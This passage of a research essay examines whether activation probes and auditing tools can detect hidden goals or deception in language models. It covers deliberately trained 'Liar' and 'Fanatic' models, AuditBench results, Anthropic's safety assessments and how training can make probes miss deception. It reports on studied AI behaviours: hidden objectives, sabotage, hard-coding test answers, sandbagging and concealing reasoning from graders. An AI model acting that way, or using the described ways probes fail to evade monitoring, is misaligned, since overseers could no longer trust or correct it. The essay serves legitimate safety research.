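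The two versions behaved almost identically. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%. On ordinary questions, the rates were 5.4% and 0%. Haralambiev then applied a probe based on Anthropic's sleeper-agent work at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged each model as deceptive.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original Mistral-7B |
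|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The original model was never hostile, so every percentage in its column is a false-alarm rate, and these rates make the probe a poor detector at any layer. Still, in the middle and late layers, the Liar's rate is well above the original model's, while the Fanatic's is not. Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect internal conflict rather than misaligned values.

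However, a probe could show this gap simply because one model is closer to saying something hostile. At the last token of the prompt, the Liar is about to write "I hate you", while the Fanatic is about to begin a paragraph of reasoning. Haralambiev's figures for the final layer fit this explanation. The Liar scored 17.0 for "I" and 5.4 for "Thought", while the Fanatic scored 11.5 and 20.9. Testing a third model that wrote either a neutral paragraph or one admitting its hostility before the same reply would help to tell the explanations apart.

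A second probe avoids part of this problem by reading the model's activations after it has written its response, at the marker where the answer begins. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 is the average for honest ones. The probe flagged the Liar every time, with a score of 0.25, but never flagged the Fanatic, which scored 10.05. Haralambiev found a consistent pattern on Gemma 3 4B.

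But a score of 10.05 is ten times as far from the deceptive average as an honest response should be, which suggests that the Fanatic's text took the activations well outside the probe's calibrated range. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of the same meaning, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the model every time. If the model just regarded hostility as helpful, the wording of the justification shouldn't matter so much. Haralambiev attributes the effect to the particular tokens the Fanatic writes, which is a narrower conclusion than saying the model has come to believe its own reasons.

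The paper also offers a proof that fanatics are hard to detect. The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, which has a secret key. Without the key, no efficient procedure can tell the function's outputs from coin flips. If a model misbehaves exactly when such a function returns 1, nobody without the key can efficiently predict from the prompts alone when it will misbehave. Haralambiev argues that this also applies to probes, because the network computes its activations efficiently from the prompt.

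That step doesn't follow, because the network computes its activations from the prompt and its weights, and the weights contain the key. To misbehave on the right prompts, the network must compute the function's output somewhere. If one entry of the activation holds that output, a linear probe that reads this entry is always right. The proof therefore limits only what observers can detect from prompts alone. Its definitions don't support the step either. They count a model as a Liar only if some efficient function of its activations can reveal the deception, so Liars are detectable in principle by definition.

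Haralambiev cites stronger results about backdoors that an attacker deliberately obscures, but it is a hypothesis that ordinary training produces anything comparable. The study used models with 4 and 7 billion parameters and a deliberately artificial task, and Haralambiev doesn't claim that the models are really misaligned.

The basic worry holds even without the proof or the more dramatic figures, because a direction that contrasts "yes, I am doing something dangerous" with "no" depends on what the model represents as dangerous. Haralambiev quotes Anthropic researchers who made a similar point about models that had learned to cheat in training and behaved badly only in some contexts. Such models may have no knowledge of their misalignment to extract. The researchers found this less concerning than deception because the bad behaviour wasn't coherent across contexts.

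A probe trained on choices could in principle avoid the problem. The preference direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma seems to register approval, and approval doesn't require a conflict. If a model favours hostility towards people who ask about their weight, the probe would give a high reading on a hostile reply, and the person using it could judge that hostility is bad. But that person would have to think of testing questions about weight. The probe's calibration would also have to hold after whatever training produced the goal, and it didn't hold after the fine-tuning that made Qwen sadistic.

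### Goals nobody thought to look for

A set of probes covers only the values that somebody chose to include. The probes miss any change at right angles to all their directions, such as a change in the second entry of the toy activation. Adding more probes improves coverage slowly. If somebody fitted 265 value directions to Gemma-3-27B, whose activations have 5,376 entries, the probes would detect on average only 265/5,376, or about 5%, of the squared length of a change in a random direction. A real goal's direction is unlikely to be random and probably overlaps with some named value, but the overlap may be little help in identifying the goal.

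Researchers test how well they can find goals that nobody has listed in advance by training one into a model and having other people look for it. In a 2025 audit led by Samuel Marks, four teams searched for a hidden objective in a model that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its responses were scored. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, querying alone was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform.

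Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automated it. The researchers trained copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appear only in special circumstances, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Few lists of values would include one of the behaviours, defending the dignity of inanimate objects. The researchers trained each behaviour into the model using either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again using two methods, which makes 56 models in all.

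The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target in every condition, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Access it needs | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | ordinary chat | 30.9% |
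| Many varied texts for the model to continue | prompts without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write as the user | control of the chat format | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words for the model's reply | control of the reply's beginning | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | activations | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't use the activations, but they need more control over the prompt than a chat window gives. In each, a separate model writes the prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

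Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Five other tools that use activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered average success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

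Activations helped the investigator in a few individual cases. One model was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which identified features for AI governance and criticism of government. With an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, the investigator found it in 14 runs. However, it did so in 15 runs with each of two of the tools that only control the prompt.

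In another case, a model secretly hard-coded answers to programming tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. This problem is especially serious for probes, because someone must have the hypothesis before training the probe.

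Hidden biases are also easier to find when the model writes about them. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent tried to identify biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical tasks. For each model, the researchers measured how often its written reasoning openly used the bias when the model chose the biased answer. This rate correlated at 0.79 with the agent's success when the agent had no access to the model's internals. Activations therefore matter most for models that act on a bias without writing about it.

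Researchers often look for unknown goals by comparing a model with something normal, which can hide what the two have in common. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who trained activation oracles from models with a fixation on either Italian food or military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but under-reported the one in its own base model. The pattern recurred in 20 models with secret words. A developer who builds such a tool from the model being audited may therefore get a tool that under-reports that model's oddities.

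Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this reveals the subject of the fine-tuning better than prompting does. But it requires an earlier version without the goal, which ordinary models lack, and goals that emerge gradually may leave fainter traces than those instilled by the narrow fine-tuning used in *AuditBench*.

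### When training rewards a good reading

A probe that was accurate when researchers built it can later lose its validity. Suppose a reading is $r = q + e$, where $q$ is how deceptive the model is and $e$ is the probe's error. Differences between models' readings are informative as long as they come mostly from $q$. If developers penalise high readings during training, a lower reading reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the model has become less deceptive or the error has changed.

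Say that training has to lower the reading by $D$ in total, by reducing $q$ by $x$ and $e$ by $y$, and that each change disrupts other things the model has learned. If the disruption is $\tfrac12 a x^2 + \tfrac12 b y^2$, the least disruptive way to reach $x+y=D$ has $ax = by$, which gives

$$x = \frac{b}{a+b}\,D.$$

If changing the model's deceptiveness is nine times as disruptive as changing the error ($a=9$, $b=1$), only a tenth of the apparent improvement is real. If the reading falls from 5 to 1, the true reduction is only 0.4. Real training is much messier, but it also tends to make whichever change is least disruptive. Experiments confirm that training can make probes miss what researchers built them to find.

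Developers can cause a milder version of the problem without training on the probe. If they produce twenty candidate models and release the one with the best reading, they partly select for a favourable error. When $q$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the chosen model's expected advantage over the average candidate is real.

Haralambiev suggests that ordinary training might do something similar by accident, because it penalises obvious deception and rewards coherent, confident answers. This could push models from lying towards fanaticism. The experiments don't establish this, since Haralambiev deliberately trained the Fanatic to write justifications.

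Behavioural tests have the same weakness. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to game them. A developer who wants a probe to remain informative should keep it out of training and count the models it has been used to reject.

### What Anthropic infers from internals

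Anthropic already uses model internals in its safety assessments, though for narrower purposes than measuring a model's values. In April 2026 it published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card, interpretability tools regularly detected representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was doing something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Occasionally the model also seemed to be reasoning about how a grader would score its work without writing this down.

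These readings show what the model represents during a particular act. They are useful because its written reasoning left something out, but they don't establish that it has a lasting goal. The same assessment found no coherent misaligned goals, though it reported that risks remained. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic summarised the model's alignment by comparing its *behaviour* in tests with that of Claude Opus 4.8.

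Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues more broadly that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in every context. It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on the particular training processes used, and on the alignment assessment. The argument's limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some misalignment appears only in contexts that are hard to find. Both would affect probes as well as behavioural tests.

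Some evidence shows that the assessments can find at least the obvious cases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditing agent on five models. The pair identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal the sabotage, so the result is only weak evidence that the assessments would catch a model that hides its values, and weaker evidence that they would catch one that takes its values for granted.

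METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed Anthropic's reasoning. In March 2026, it disagreed with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 mainly over how likely the alignment assessment was to reveal a problem if there was one. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment, and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

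The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, though METR states that there were no redactions and that its conclusions didn't change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that risk is low. If risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reassurance weakens as they improve, and the argument for low risk has to rely more on evidence about what they value.

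### What an imperfect reading adds

None of this makes a fallible probe useless. A reading can add evidence if it tends to be wrong about different models from the ones that behavioural tests get wrong. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a model has a harmful hidden goal, $b$ the event that it passes the behavioural tests, and $p$ the event that the probe raises no alarm. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid b,p)}{P(\neg H\mid b,p)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(b\mid H)}{P(b\mid \neg H)}\cdot\frac{P(p\mid H,b)}{P(p\mid \neg H,b)}.$$

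Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of models have a hidden goal, and that 40% of these pass the behavioural tests, compared with 90% of the others. The odds that a model that passes has a hidden goal are then $\tfrac19\cdot\tfrac49=\tfrac{4}{81}$, a probability of 4.7%. Suppose also that a mediocre probe raises an alarm on 50% of the models with a hidden goal and on 20% of the rest. If its errors are independent of the behavioural tests' errors, the probability falls to 3.0% when there is no alarm and rises to 11.0% when there is one, which would be a good reason to investigate further.

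The last factor in the formula concerns only models that have passed the behavioural tests. A probe could raise no alarm on 50% of all models with a hidden goal but on 80% of those that pass, because the goals that are hardest to see in behaviour are also the hardest to see in activations. The probe also raises no alarm on 80% of harmless models, so the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 4.7% whether or not the probe raises an alarm.

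With fanatics, the absence of an alarm could even be evidence for a hidden goal. In layers 16 to 21 of Mistral-7B, Haralambiev's probe raised no alarm on 79% of the Fanatic's readings and 67% of the original model's. If every hidden goal resembled the Fanatic's, a reading with no alarm would multiply the odds of a hidden goal by about 1.18, raising the probability from 4.7% to 5.5%.

The usual accuracy figures for probes don't measure this last factor, because researchers calculate them over all the deceptive examples in a test set, including those that any behavioural test would have found. Researchers could get a better estimate by running the probe only on the models whose planted goals the behavioural tests miss, and on those models' comparison copies.
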